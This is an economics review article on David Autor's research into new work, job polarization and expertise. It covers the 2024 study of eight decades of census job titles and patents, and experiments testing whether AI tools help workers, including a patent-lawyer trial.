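# David Autor and the argument that new work will preserve workers' position

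## How economists came to study new work, before 2022

Machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, yet most working-age adults in industrial countries still have jobs. One of several explanations economists offer is new work, meaning job tasks and specialties that require human expertise and that nobody recognized as jobs before. Electricians did new work when electric power first reached factories and homes, and web designers did it in the 1990s. The economist most closely associated with this explanation is David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who earlier studied how computers changed American jobs and how Chinese import competition hurt American workers.

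### Why machines did not use up the work

In 1900, 41 percent of American workers were in agriculture. By 2000 the figure was 2 percent, mostly because of tractors and other machinery. Over the same century the share of the population in paid work rose, and unemployment fluctuated with the business cycle but showed no long-run increase. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, gives two main reasons for this, neither of which depends on new kinds of work.

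Autor argues that automating part of a job tends to make the rest of it more valuable. His example, taken from the economist James Bessen, is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet teller employment rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them, helped by deregulation. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. The example is less comforting than it first looks, because tellers shrank as a share of all workers and a teller who could only count cash was unlikely to do well.

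The other reason is that people spend what they gain. Autor estimated that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Most chose to work more and buy more, including restaurant meals, haircuts and medical care, which other people had to supply.

Most economists accept this history as far as the number of jobs goes. In a 2014 poll of leading academics, which Autor (2014) discusses in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, 88 percent agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. But 43 percent of the same panel agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated over the previous decade. An explanation of why there are plenty of jobs does not necessarily explain whether they pay well.

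### The task approach

Economists needed a more detailed account than "machines replace labor" to say which workers gain and which lose. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated a job as a bundle of tasks, each a single activity that a person or a machine can carry out, and asked which tasks a computer could do. They concluded that it could do any task that a machine can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules. They used "routine" as a technical term for such tasks, which need not be dull. Examples include bookkeeping calculations and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled check were not routine, because in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for them.

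Their model fits in one line. Output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β,

where L_R is routine labor, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labor and β lies between 0 and 1. Inside the bracket, computers and routine workers simply add up, so a firm will pay a routine worker no more than the equivalent computing costs, and pay for routine work falls along with the price of computing. Nonroutine labor multiplies the bracket. As computing gets cheaper and firms buy more of it, an hour of nonroutine work becomes worth more.

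The three economists then matched the US Labor Department's descriptions of occupations to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Workers' time on routine tasks fell from the 1970s onward, and their time on analytic and interactive tasks rose. The shift was largest in the industries that computerized fastest. It was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread, which is some evidence that computers caused it. They estimated that the model could explain 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

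Routine tasks were in clerical and production jobs, in the middle of the pay scale. Computers could not do the problem-solving and persuasion required in the professions and management, or the hands-on work of low-paid services such as cleaning, cooking and personal care. Middle-paid jobs therefore shrank as a share of employment while high-paid and low-paid jobs grew, a pattern that Maarten Goos and Alan Manning named job polarization in 2003. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. The share of employment in middle-paid occupations also fell in all 16 European Union economies for which Autor reports figures, by between 5 and 15 percentage points from 1993 to 2010. Autor also lists offshoring, weaker unions and changes in the minimum wage among the causes.

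Pay did not follow the same pattern. Professionals earned more, because computers made them more productive and because it takes years to train a new doctor or lawyer. Low-paid service workers mostly did not, since almost anyone can enter those jobs, including people who had lost office and factory work to computers. After 2000, service employment grew faster than before while service wages fell. This matters for the argument about new work because demand for a kind of labor can grow without raising its pay if enough other people can do it.

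### Polanyi's paradox

Autor popularized an explanation for why judgment seemed safe from automation. It comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People break an egg into a bowl, recognize a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph without being able to state the rules they follow. A programmer who cannot state the rules cannot put them into code. Autor called this constraint Polanyi's paradox. Because professional work is full of tacit knowledge, the paradox seemed to protect it, while cheap computing made it more productive.

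But the protection always depended on how people programmed computers, not on anything special about judgment. In 2003 Autor and colleagues wrote that creative and problem-solving tasks do not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerization, and noted in passing that pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, was under development. By 2014 Autor described machine learning as an attempt to get around the paradox by having machines infer the unstated rules from human examples, though he still thought the obstacles were immense. Machines now drive taxis, read handwriting and write persuasive paragraphs, so most of the standard examples of tasks that computers can't do no longer hold.

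The 2003 model also has a gap unrelated to AI. It contains routine and nonroutine tasks but no process that creates new ones. If the list of tasks is fixed and machines keep taking over more of them, people end up crowded into the tasks that are left.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, and Pascual Restrepo built a model in which the list of tasks can grow. In their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, technology affects labor in two ways. Automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, which is the displacement effect. New tasks for people bring back demand for labor, which is the reinstatement effect.

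Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, with equal spending on each, and people do 60 of them. Labor's share of income is then 60 percent. If machines take over 10 of those 60 tasks, the share drops to 50 percent. Now suppose 10 new tasks, all done by people, replace 10 old tasks that machines were doing. People again do 60 of the 100 tasks, and labor's share returns to 60 percent.

Labor's share recovers more when new tasks replace ones that machines were doing. If the 10 new tasks were added to the old 100, people would do 60 of 110 and labor's share would recover only to about 55 percent. In the model, tasks run from N − 1 to N, in increasing order of how good people are at them relative to machines. Machines do every task up to a threshold I and people do the rest, so in the equal-slices case labor's share is N − I. Automation raises I, while new tasks raise N and displace the oldest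 tasks, which machines were doing.

Workers can earn more in total even as their share of output falls, because automation also makes the economy more productive. In the example, output would have to grow by a fifth for workers as a group to earn as much at a 50 percent share as they did at 60 percent. Automation could raise output that much if it cut costs greatly, but not if it were only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaced.

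The recovery to 60 percent depends on whether people or machines do the 10 new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo define new tasks as ones in which labor has a comparative advantage, which in practice means that people do them better or more cheaply than machines can. Under that definition, new tasks always raise the labor share and the demand for labor. But the model assumes this advantage rather than demonstrating it. If machines did the new tasks from the start, labor's share in the example would stay at 50 percent.

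The two economists attributed the slow growth of US employment over the preceding three decades to slower productivity growth, weaker reinstatement, and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing. This is a serious warning, but the evidence was indirect. They inferred the arrival of new tasks from industry-level data, such as changes in each industry's labor share, without observing the tasks themselves.

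### The first count of new job titles

Jeffrey Lin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, mainly wanted to explain why some cities adapt to new technology faster than others in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2011). To measure adaptation, he used the lists of job titles that US government agencies maintain to classify workers. Officials add a title when a new kind of job becomes common enough, so the titles added between two editions of a list are a rough record of new work.

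Some titles are new only because officials renamed or split old ones. Lin used the agencies' conversion tables to remove these, 310 of them from the 1991 list alone. That left 1,152 new titles in 1977, 830 in 1991 and 840 in 2000. The lists do not record how many people hold each title, so he estimated it. In 2000, for example, 29 of the 30 titles for network and data communication analysts were new, so he counted 29 out of every 30 of these analysts as doing new work. This method assumes that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. A check against a 1971 survey with finer job codes suggested that the assumption was good enough for comparing places.

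On this basis, Lin estimated in the working-paper version (2009) that 8.5 percent of American workers were in new work in 1980, 8.2 percent in 1990 and 4.4 percent in 2000. Lin warns against reading these figures as a decline. The 2000 figure comes from a different catalog with more than twice as many titles, and the intervals between editions also differ.

People in new work were more educated than average, especially from 1990 on, and they earned more. In 1990 and 2000 they earned over 30 percent more than otherwise similar workers. Lin cautioned that people in new jobs may be more able in ways that census data don't measure, or that employers may have to pay extra to get anyone to risk a career in an untested occupation. Neither explanation establishes that new work raises pay for workers in general.

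By the late 2010s, economists had no direct measurements to support their theory of new work. Their existing measure of new work covered a few decades, switched sources midway and had been designed to answer a question about cities. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes an almost complete lack of direct, consistent measurement of new tasks or of the forces that produce them. Autor had begun trying to fill this gap with Anna Salomons, an economist then at Utrecht University. KCUR (2019) reported early results that sorted new job titles by type. Some were "frontier work" tied to new technology, such as robotic machine operator (1990) and wind turbine technician (2010). More were "wealth work", meaning services for well-off customers. A 2021 draft of *New Frontiers*, by Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, extended the count to cover 1940 to 2018.

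### The argument in three steps

Autor and Salomons build on Acemoglu and Restrepo's displacement and reinstatement model, and Autor has written with Acemoglu, but the two pairs emphasize different things. For Acemoglu and Restrepo, a new task matters because it moves the boundary between the work of people and machines, and they worry that the boundary has lately been moving in favor of machines. Autor and Salomons emphasize expertise, the knowledge or competence that a task requires. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) writes that expertise earns a premium only when it is both necessary and scarce. On this view, new work helps workers because it keeps creating a need for knowledge that few people yet have.

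The case for expecting new work to preserve workers' position is that new tasks appear, people do them, and doing them maintains both workers' pay and the leverage they have because others need their labor.

Lin's counts were already decent evidence that new tasks appear, at least up to 2000. They are little help in predicting future tasks, and *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations. It was harder to test whether people do the new tasks. Lists of job titles describe what people do for a living, so they include only new tasks that went to people and omit any that went straight to machines.

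The argument had the least evidence for its step from new work to workers' pay and leverage. Lin measured a wage premium only for people in new jobs, a small and well-educated minority, and no one had measured leverage. The share of US national income going to workers has fallen by 10 percent since the early 2000s, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, even though new job titles kept appearing. This step matters because, as Autor points out in his chapter *Paradox of Abundance* (2015), scarce labor is the main source of income for most people in a market economy. If cheap capital could replace their labor, society would be richer overall, but people who own no capital might struggle to make a living.

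## The study of eight decades of new job titles, 2022 to 2024

Autor and Salomons wrote the full study with Caroline Chin of MIT and Bryan Seegmiller of Northwestern University. They released it as a working paper in 2022 and published it in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024. They set out to determine where new work appears, what causes it, and whether the same causes raise the demand for labor.

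### Finding the new titles

Americans describe their jobs on census forms in their own words. Census Bureau clerks, known as coders, look up each description in an index of about 35,000 occupation titles, grouped into several hundred broader occupations. When coders repeatedly find a description that fits no title, they refer it to their managers, who decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. The Bureau added "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. People did these jobs earlier, but in numbers too small to justify an entry. Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, but the Bureau didn't add "airplane designer" until 1950.

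Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index from 1930 to 2018 with the one before, first with software and then by hand. They threw out titles that only reworded old ones. "Software applications developer" did not count because "software developer" was already in the index. A title counted if it added a specialization, a tool or method, or an educational requirement. "Technician, fingernail" (2000) and "solar photovoltaic electrician" (2018) both qualified. People had looked after nails and wired buildings long before, so new work is often less novel than it sounds. It may be a new specialty within an old trade, or a niche that has grown large enough to support full-time jobs. Many new titles also have no obvious link to technology, such as tattooer (1950), conference planner (1990) and drama therapist (2018).

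The Bureau rarely removes a title, because someone may still write it on a form. The study therefore records new work but not the disappearance of old work.

### How much of today's work is new

The best-known result is that roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 held job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

Autor and colleagues estimated the number of these workers rather than counting them. They used Lin's method, which is based on the share of each occupation's titles that are new. If 1,000 people work in an occupation with ten titles in the index, six of them new since 1940, the estimate is 600 people in new work. But if 800 of the 1,000 actually have one of the old titles, the true number is at most 200. Autor and colleagues call their estimates approximate. When they checked the method against individual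 records from 1940, occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the number of workers rose less than proportionally.

The same four economists later gained access to confidential survey responses in which people describe their jobs. In their 2026 paper for the MIT Stone Center, they matched these descriptions to the index and found that 18.3 percent of workers from 2011 to 2023 were in titles added since 1970. The share-of-titles method gives 32.8 percent for the same titles. In sales, that method gives 45 percent and the direct count gives 7 percent, while for technicians the two nearly agree. The direct count is deliberately conservative, since it treats doubtful matches as old work. Even so, the 60 percent figure is probably too high. If the same ratio between the two measures held for all titles since 1940, the true share would be about a third,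 though this is only a rough guide because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to gain workers.

The 60 percent is also a running total over eight decades, so it is of little use for measuring the pace of new work. Esposito and Zhang (2026) used the study's published data to calculate the flow for several periods in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a paper mainly about why job losses show up in the data before job creation.

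| Year of measurement | Period in which the titles were added | Estimated share of employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1930s | 9.7% |
| 1950 | 1940s | 26.7% |
| 1990 | 1980s | 3.8% |
| 2000 | 1990s | 11.4% |
| 2018 | 2000–2018 | 9.9% |

These figures come from the share-of-titles method. Each is a share of a different year's employment, so they cannot be added together. The figure for 1950 partly reflects a reorganization of the index. The last row covers 18 years, so its figure works out to about 5.5 percent per decade. The figure for 1990 is low, but the MIT Stone Center paper attributes the small number of titles added that year to the Bureau's priorities rather than a real slowdown. Lin's estimates, which are based on other lists, show the opposite pattern, with more new work in 1990 than in 2000.

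The method is least accurate for recent titles, because it assumes that a new title immediately has its full share of workers. It gives 9.7 percent for 1940, but when Autor and colleagues matched individual records from that year, they found only 2.6 percent of workers in titles new that decade. The direct counts show no clear slowdown over the long run. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers held titles from the previous two decades, and 18.3 percent of recent workers held titles from roughly five decades. Both work out to a little under 4 percent per decade. New titles keep appearing and people fill them, though in smaller numbers than the famous figure implies.

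### The shift away from the middle

Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work. Typists, bookkeepers, foremen and mechanics gained many new titles, and these were middle-paid jobs open to people without a degree. After 1980, new work in construction, transportation, production and clerical jobs dropped sharply. For college graduates, new professional work fully offset this drop. For workers with a high school education or less, most of the replacement was in low-paid personal and health services, with a modest increase in professional work.

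The direct counts support this. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work were in production or clerical jobs, while from 2011 to 2023 more than four in ten were professionals or managers.

Economists had mostly explained job polarization as the loss of existing middle-paid jobs to computers and trade. Autor and colleagues add that middle-paid occupations stopped gaining new kinds of work. Bank tellers, whose numbers held up long after cash machines arrived, are among the occupations that added few new job titles after 1980. So new work did not help everyone equally, and for less educated workers it increasingly meant jobs that many other people could also do.

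### Sorting inventions by their wording

To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues needed to distinguish two kinds of innovation. They define augmentation innovations as those that improve or widen what an occupation produces, and automation innovations as those that substitute for the labor used to produce it. They then used these definitions to sort US patents from 1920 to 2018.

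1. They turned each patent into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its words, so that texts about similar things get similar lists even if they use different words.
2. They did the same for two descriptions of each occupation. The titles in the census index stand for what the occupation produces, and the task descriptions in the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* stand for what its workers do.
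3. They scored the similarity of every patent to every description and kept the top 15 percent of matches in each decade.
4. They added up each occupation's matches, giving more weight to patents that other inventors cited often. The totals are the occupation's exposure to augmentation and to automation.

A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matches the titles of the occupation that includes nail technicians, so it counts as augmentation for them. A later patent on efficient solar power conversion matches the titles of the occupation that includes solar electricians. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing machine matches the tasks of mail handlers, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matches those of laundry workers, so both count as automation. A patent can also count as both. A system for securing data counts as augmentation for computer scientists and automation for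 office machine operators.

This measure is crude because it captures similar wording rather than what an invention did to anyone's job. It also does not separate the two kinds of exposure well, because occupations with a lot of one tend to have a lot of the other (the correlation was 0.74 after 1980). The method risks circularity too, since the index supplies both the new titles and the text that defines augmentation. Autor and colleagues tested for this by removing each decade's new titles before matching the patents, and got similar results.

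### What brings new titles

Occupations with 10 percent more augmentation exposure gained about 2 percent more new titles over a decade. This relationship appears in 11 of 12 broad occupational groups, all except transportation. Automation exposure also predicts new titles on its own, but that relationship nearly disappears once the calculation includes augmentation.

Demand could also explain this pattern. If households start buying more solar power, inventors will patent more solar equipment and electricians will specialize in it, whether or not the patents cause the specialization. Autor and colleagues therefore used breakthrough patents to find differences in patenting that current demand could not explain. Breakthrough patents differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, which suggests that later inventors built on them. About two decades after a field has many breakthroughs,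 it tends to produce more patents of every kind. Breakthroughs in 1960 are unlikely to have been a response to the demand for electricians in 1980.

So the four economists compared occupations that matched many breakthroughs from twenty years earlier with occupations that matched few, holding overall earlier patenting constant. They used only the part of current exposure that the old breakthroughs predict. The result was about the same. Occupations with 10 percent more exposure to augmentation had 2 percent more new titles, and exposure to automation had no reliable effect in either direction. This approach works only if an old breakthrough affects an occupation solely through later patents. That is plausible but hard to verify, since a breakthrough could also make a product cheaper and so raise demand for the people who sell or repair it.

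Autor and colleagues found no sign that automating an occupation's tasks leads to new specialties in that occupation, so the study does not support the common claim that automation destroys some jobs and creates others. The new titles came with a different kind of invention. Autor and colleagues also note that automation may well create new tasks for machines, which they could not measure.

Demand also affects which occupations gain new titles. Occupations that faced more competition from Chinese imports after 1990 gained fewer new titles than similar occupations, though they had not lagged in the two decades before. Because old and young households buy different things, Autor and colleagues could use changes in the population's age to predict which occupations would see demand grow, and those occupations gained titles faster. Growing demand helps explain new titles among waiters, housekeepers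 and practical nurses, whose work inventors did little to augment.

Government spending can have a similar effect. The MIT Stone Center paper compares counties where the US government financed large factories during the Second World War with similar counties that got none. The share of workers in new work did not differ between the two groups in 1940. By 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the factory counties, against an overall level of about 7 percent.

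### Effects on employment, and their weakening

A new title does not necessarily mean more jobs, so Autor and colleagues tested the effects on employment separately by comparing occupations within the same industry. Using the breakthrough method, they estimated that 10 percent more augmentation exposure raises an occupation's employment by 0.36 percent over a decade, and that 10 percent more automation exposure lowers it by 0.42 percent. Exposure varies by far more than 10 percent, so these effects are larger than they look. In the data on new titles, one standard deviation of augmentation exposure is about a thirtyfold difference in matched patents.

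This is decent evidence that the two kinds of invention have opposite effects. It also suggests that the wording method measures a real difference between them. Augmentation raised total pay slightly more than it raised employment, by 0.44 percent after adjusting for changes in who does the work, so pay per worker may have risen too.

The balance between augmentation and automation seems to have worsened for workers. The study measures the effect of each on employment with a coefficient, where 10 would mean 1 percent more employment per decade for 10 percent more exposure. The coefficient for augmentation fell from 5.24 in 1940–1980 to 2.79 in 1980–2018, while the coefficient for automation went from −2.79 to −5.07. The effect of augmentation on new job titles also fell, by between a third and a half.

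The early estimates behind this weakening are imprecise. The automation figure of −2.79 has a standard error of 2.95, so it could easily be zero, and the changes between the two periods are within the margin of error. But the simpler estimates that do not use breakthroughs are much more precise, and they changed in the same direction by more than chance would readily explain. A bigger worry is that a unit of exposure may not mean the same thing in 1950 as in 2000, because patents and job descriptions have changed. Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new for definite conclusions about acceleration. The weakening is more believable because it fits what Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from entirely different data.

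### Whether the gains offset the losses

None of these estimates can show that new work made up for automation in the economy as a whole. They compare occupations with one another, so they don't measure anything that raises or lowers employment across all occupations. Suppose new medical equipment leads hospitals to hire 100 more technicians, all of whom leave clerical jobs. Technician employment grows relative to clerical employment, and the comparison would look much the same if the 100 had been out of work instead.

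Esposito and Zhang made a rough comparison of new work and lost work from 1990 to 2018. By the share-of-titles method, the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time workers were in titles added since 1990. Shrinking occupations lost 11.1 million, so new work was 2.9 times as large as the losses. A stricter standard, which counts every occupation that failed to keep pace with total employment, gives a shortfall of 29.6 million and a ratio of only 1.09. That ratio would fall below one if the method overstated new work by even a tenth, and the direct counts suggest a much larger overstatement. The calculation also does not separate automation from other causes of decline, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge. Whether new work offset the losses therefore remains an open question, even for the period before AI.

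### What new work pays

In the 1940 records, people with new job titles earned 6 percent more than similar people with older titles in the same occupation. Lin's caution that people in new jobs may simply be more able applies here too.

The MIT Stone Center paper has much better data, covering 18 million survey responses from 2011 to 2023. People with job titles added since 1970 earned 15.6 log points more than other workers (for small gaps, log points are close to percentages). Most of that gap arises because new titles cluster in better-paid occupations. Among people of similar education and age in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium was 1.8 log points. It depends heavily on how new the title is and whether it is linked to technology.

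| Period in which the title was added | All new work | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

The expertise argument predicts this pattern, since knowledge becomes less scarce as more people acquire it. The data cannot confirm that explanation, because they cover titles of different ages at one time and do not follow the same title as it ages. The premium could also fade because demand for the skill falls.

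There is some evidence that people learn something of lasting value from new work. The four economists linked records for 1.8 million people across the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Those who had been in new work in 1940 earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than similar people who had not, whether or not they were still in new work. The gap shrinks to 0.7 percent, barely distinguishable from zero, when 1940 earnings are also held constant.

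The premium is too small to raise workers' pay much as a group. A gain of 1.8 percent for 18 percent of workers is about a third of one percent of total pay, and it goes disproportionately to the young and the highly educated. If new work has held up pay more widely, it must have done so by raising the demand for labor in general, which these wage comparisons do not measure. Because the premium had disappeared for titles from the 1970s, even the direct benefit depends on new kinds of expertise continuing to emerge.

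## The 2024 essay on AI and the middle class, and tests of it since

In February 2024 Autor published an essay on AI in the magazine Noema, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class*. The working-paper version is *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*. Starting from the idea that pay follows scarce expertise, Autor argues that AI, used well, could help restore the middle-paid jobs that automation and globalization removed. He calls this a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast.

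### The argument from scarce expertise

Air traffic controllers and crossing guards do broadly the same job, which is to make quick decisions that keep vehicles from hitting people. In 2022 the median controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Controllers need years of training, while most states require none for guards. Autor points out that most controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but most guards could not fill in as controllers.

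In Autor's account, technology has twice changed which kind of expertise is scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, artisans such as blacksmiths and clockmakers spent years learning procedures and the judgment to adapt them to each piece. Factories broke this work into simple steps that almost anyone could do, including children. As machinery became more complex, employers needed people to operate and repair it, and to type and keep accounts. Autor calls these skills "mass expertise". They involved following rules well, with little room for judgment, and they helped build a new middle class as more Americans finished high school. Computers then took over much of this rule-following and made professionals' judgment more valuable.

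AI could reverse this second change because it learns from examples and can support judgment. Autor proposes that people with some relevant training could use it to make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. More people would then do well-paid work, and expensive services would become cheaper. Relative to US household incomes, the price of healthcare rose by around 200 percent over four decades and that of education by around 600 percent. The argument depends on workers having the relevant training. Autor expects AI to be like a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is a hazard for a home hobbyist.

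The essay mainly proposes spreading existing expert tasks among more people, which is a different argument from the one about new work. The proposal could succeed or fail whether or not new job titles appear. Autor does mention that most current jobs are in specialties that arose after 1940, and he expects AI to create more. He also concedes that automation has recently outpaced new work, and that the people whose expertise AI displaces are unlikely to be the ones whose expertise it makes valuable.

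### Nurse practitioners

The essay's main example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients, interpret tests and prescribe medication, which only physicians used to do. Employment of nurse practitioners rose from about 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, when their median salary was $125,900.

The nurse practitioner role developed without AI. In the early 1960s, some nurses and doctors saw that primary care physicians were becoming scarce and that nurses could do more than the rules allowed. They started training programs, set up certification and fought the American Medical Association, the physicians' main lobby, to change the law on who may practice. Electronic medical records later helped by giving nurse practitioners fuller information about their patients.

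The nurse practitioner example is good evidence that large numbers of less elite workers can take on expert decisions and earn well from it. It is weaker evidence that AI would bring this about, because the main barrier was legal and better software would not have removed it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue more generally that the expertise a job requires depends on licensing rules as well as technology. Nurse practitioners also have master's degrees, while the essay is most concerned about the 60 percent of American adults without a bachelor's degree.

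### The experiments in the essay

Autor cites three experiments as proof of concept, all with AI tools from 2023 or earlier. Sida Peng of Microsoft Research and colleagues found that programmers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished a set task about 56 percent faster. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave ChatGPT to half of a group of professionals doing writing tasks. Those who had it took 40 percent less time, and the weakest writers among them wrote about as well as the median writer without it.

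In the third experiment, set in a real workplace, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of MIT studied customer-service agents whose software suggested replies. Productivity rose by about 14 percent, and novices gained most. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, gives later figures of 15 percent overall and around 30 percent for less experienced and less skilled agents. Leigh also describes a randomized experiment in which AI cut the productivity advantage of better-educated workers by about three-quarters, which is closer to what Autor hopes for in the essay.

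Nikhil Agarwal of MIT and colleagues, by contrast, found in a fourth experiment that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses, even though the predictions were at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the doctors in the study. The doctors often overrode the AI when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain. Autor concludes that doctors need training to use such tools. He may be right, but the result also raises the possibility that AI would do better alone.

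These experiments mostly show what people can produce while using the tool. The customer-service study also found some lasting learning. During software outages, agents who had used the AI were still more productive than before they got it. But none of the experiments tested whether AI helped anyone move into a more expert occupation.

### Automating easy tasks and hard tasks

In 2025, Autor and Neil Thompson, also of MIT, published *Expertise*, a theory of how automation changes the value of expertise. They assume that someone who can do a difficult task can also do every easier one, and that tasks come in bundles, so each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that have not been automated.

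The effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks machines take over. If they take the hardest ones, people with less training can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. If they take the easiest ones, workers spend their time on the hard tasks that remain. These workers produce more of what is scarce and fewer people qualify for the job, so pay rises and employment falls.

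Two kinds of clerk illustrate the theory. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers took over | Filing, basic arithmetic | Tracking stock, calculating prices |
| What remained | Complex reconciliation, problem-solving | Counting, stocking shelves |
| Workers, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
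| Real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Online retail also increased the demand for warehouse workers, but higher demand alone should have raised inventory clerks' pay, and their pay fell. The accounting figures are more ambiguous. Average pay would rise if the least skilled clerks left, even if nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that employment may have fallen because fewer clerks could now do all the accounting anyone wanted.

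Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 US occupations by comparing government task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. They rated a task's expertise by how specialized its vocabulary was, looking for words that are rare in everyday English and belong to a particular field, such as plumbing or engineering. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they report that when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. Employment moved in the opposite direction, as the theory predicts.

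Occupations that gained tasks tended to grow and to pay more. But for a given number of tasks, adding expert tasks was associated with higher pay and adding inexpert ones with lower pay. New work that most people could already do may therefore create jobs without improving wages.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes one early test on AI itself, in which Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) studied job postings in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT launched, wages rose slightly more in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks. The effect is small, but its direction fits the theory.

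### When wider access lowers pay

Autor and Thompson's theory creates a problem for the essay, in which Autor wants AI to let more people do expert work. They write that an influx of newly qualified workers tends to reduce wages.

Suppose 100 specialists earn $200,000 each and 300 assistants earn $60,000. AI lets the assistants do the specialists' work, and pay for it settles at $110,000. The specialists lose a lot, but 300 people move into the middle class and customers pay less. This is roughly what Autor hopes for, since he wants to reduce the monopoly power of the professions. Now suppose the AI is so good that 3,000 people can do the work, and pay settles at $45,000. The assistants are then worse off than before, even though they can do work once reserved for specialists.

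The essay's proposal helps the middle class only if AI lowers the barrier to entry without removing it, or if demand grows enough to absorb everyone who enters. Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and software is almost limitless. But nothing in the theory ensures that AI will stop short of removing the barrier. London cab drivers, Autor's own example, spent years memorizing the city's streets, and phone apps then removed the barrier by making that knowledge worthless.

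More recent work on the same data makes the problem look somewhat worse. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, measured how many occupations share each task. From 1980 to 2018, wages grew more slowly in occupations that added tasks already common elsewhere, and faster in those that added distinctive ones. The economists suggest that workers who do the same tasks are easier to replace with one another, which weakens their bargaining power. This correlation does not show that nurses lose by taking on doctors' tasks, which are harder than their previous ones. But it suggests that spreading existing tasks across more occupations is a less reliable way to raise pay than creating new tasks.

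### The patent-lawyer experiment

If the barrier has to remain partly in place, it matters whether people who work with AI still acquire their own expertise. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues tested this in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, a working paper from September 2026 that Google publicized in October. They recruited 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms. For three months, 90 of them, chosen at random, had an AI drafting assistant and the other 43 did not.

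Park (2026) describes the tests in the Korean-language summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. The lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention after about 10 days and again after about 90, and those in the AI group used the tool. Attorneys at an independent firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The AI group's drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better the first time and 0.38 the second. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than their seniors.

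In the last test, the lawyers had to correct a draft full of errors without using AI. The errors included words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Senior lawyers who had spent three months with the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, more of those who had used the tool got either high or low scores.

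Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*). A performance equalizer narrows the gap in what people produce with the tool, while a skill disequalizer widens the gap in what they can do without it. The customer-service and writing experiments mainly measured performance, but skill may matter more for pay. If a junior lawyer writes a good draft only because of the tool, any other junior with the same tool can do so too, so the ability is not scarce.

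The result fits the essay's claim that AI helps people who already have a foundation, and it counts against the hope that using AI will give people that foundation. But only 24 juniors took the final test, seven of them in the group without AI, so the margin of error is large enough that juniors could have gained as much as seniors did. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), allowed for up to 350 participants. Almost a third of the 133 who began did not finish, though the two groups dropped out at similar rates.

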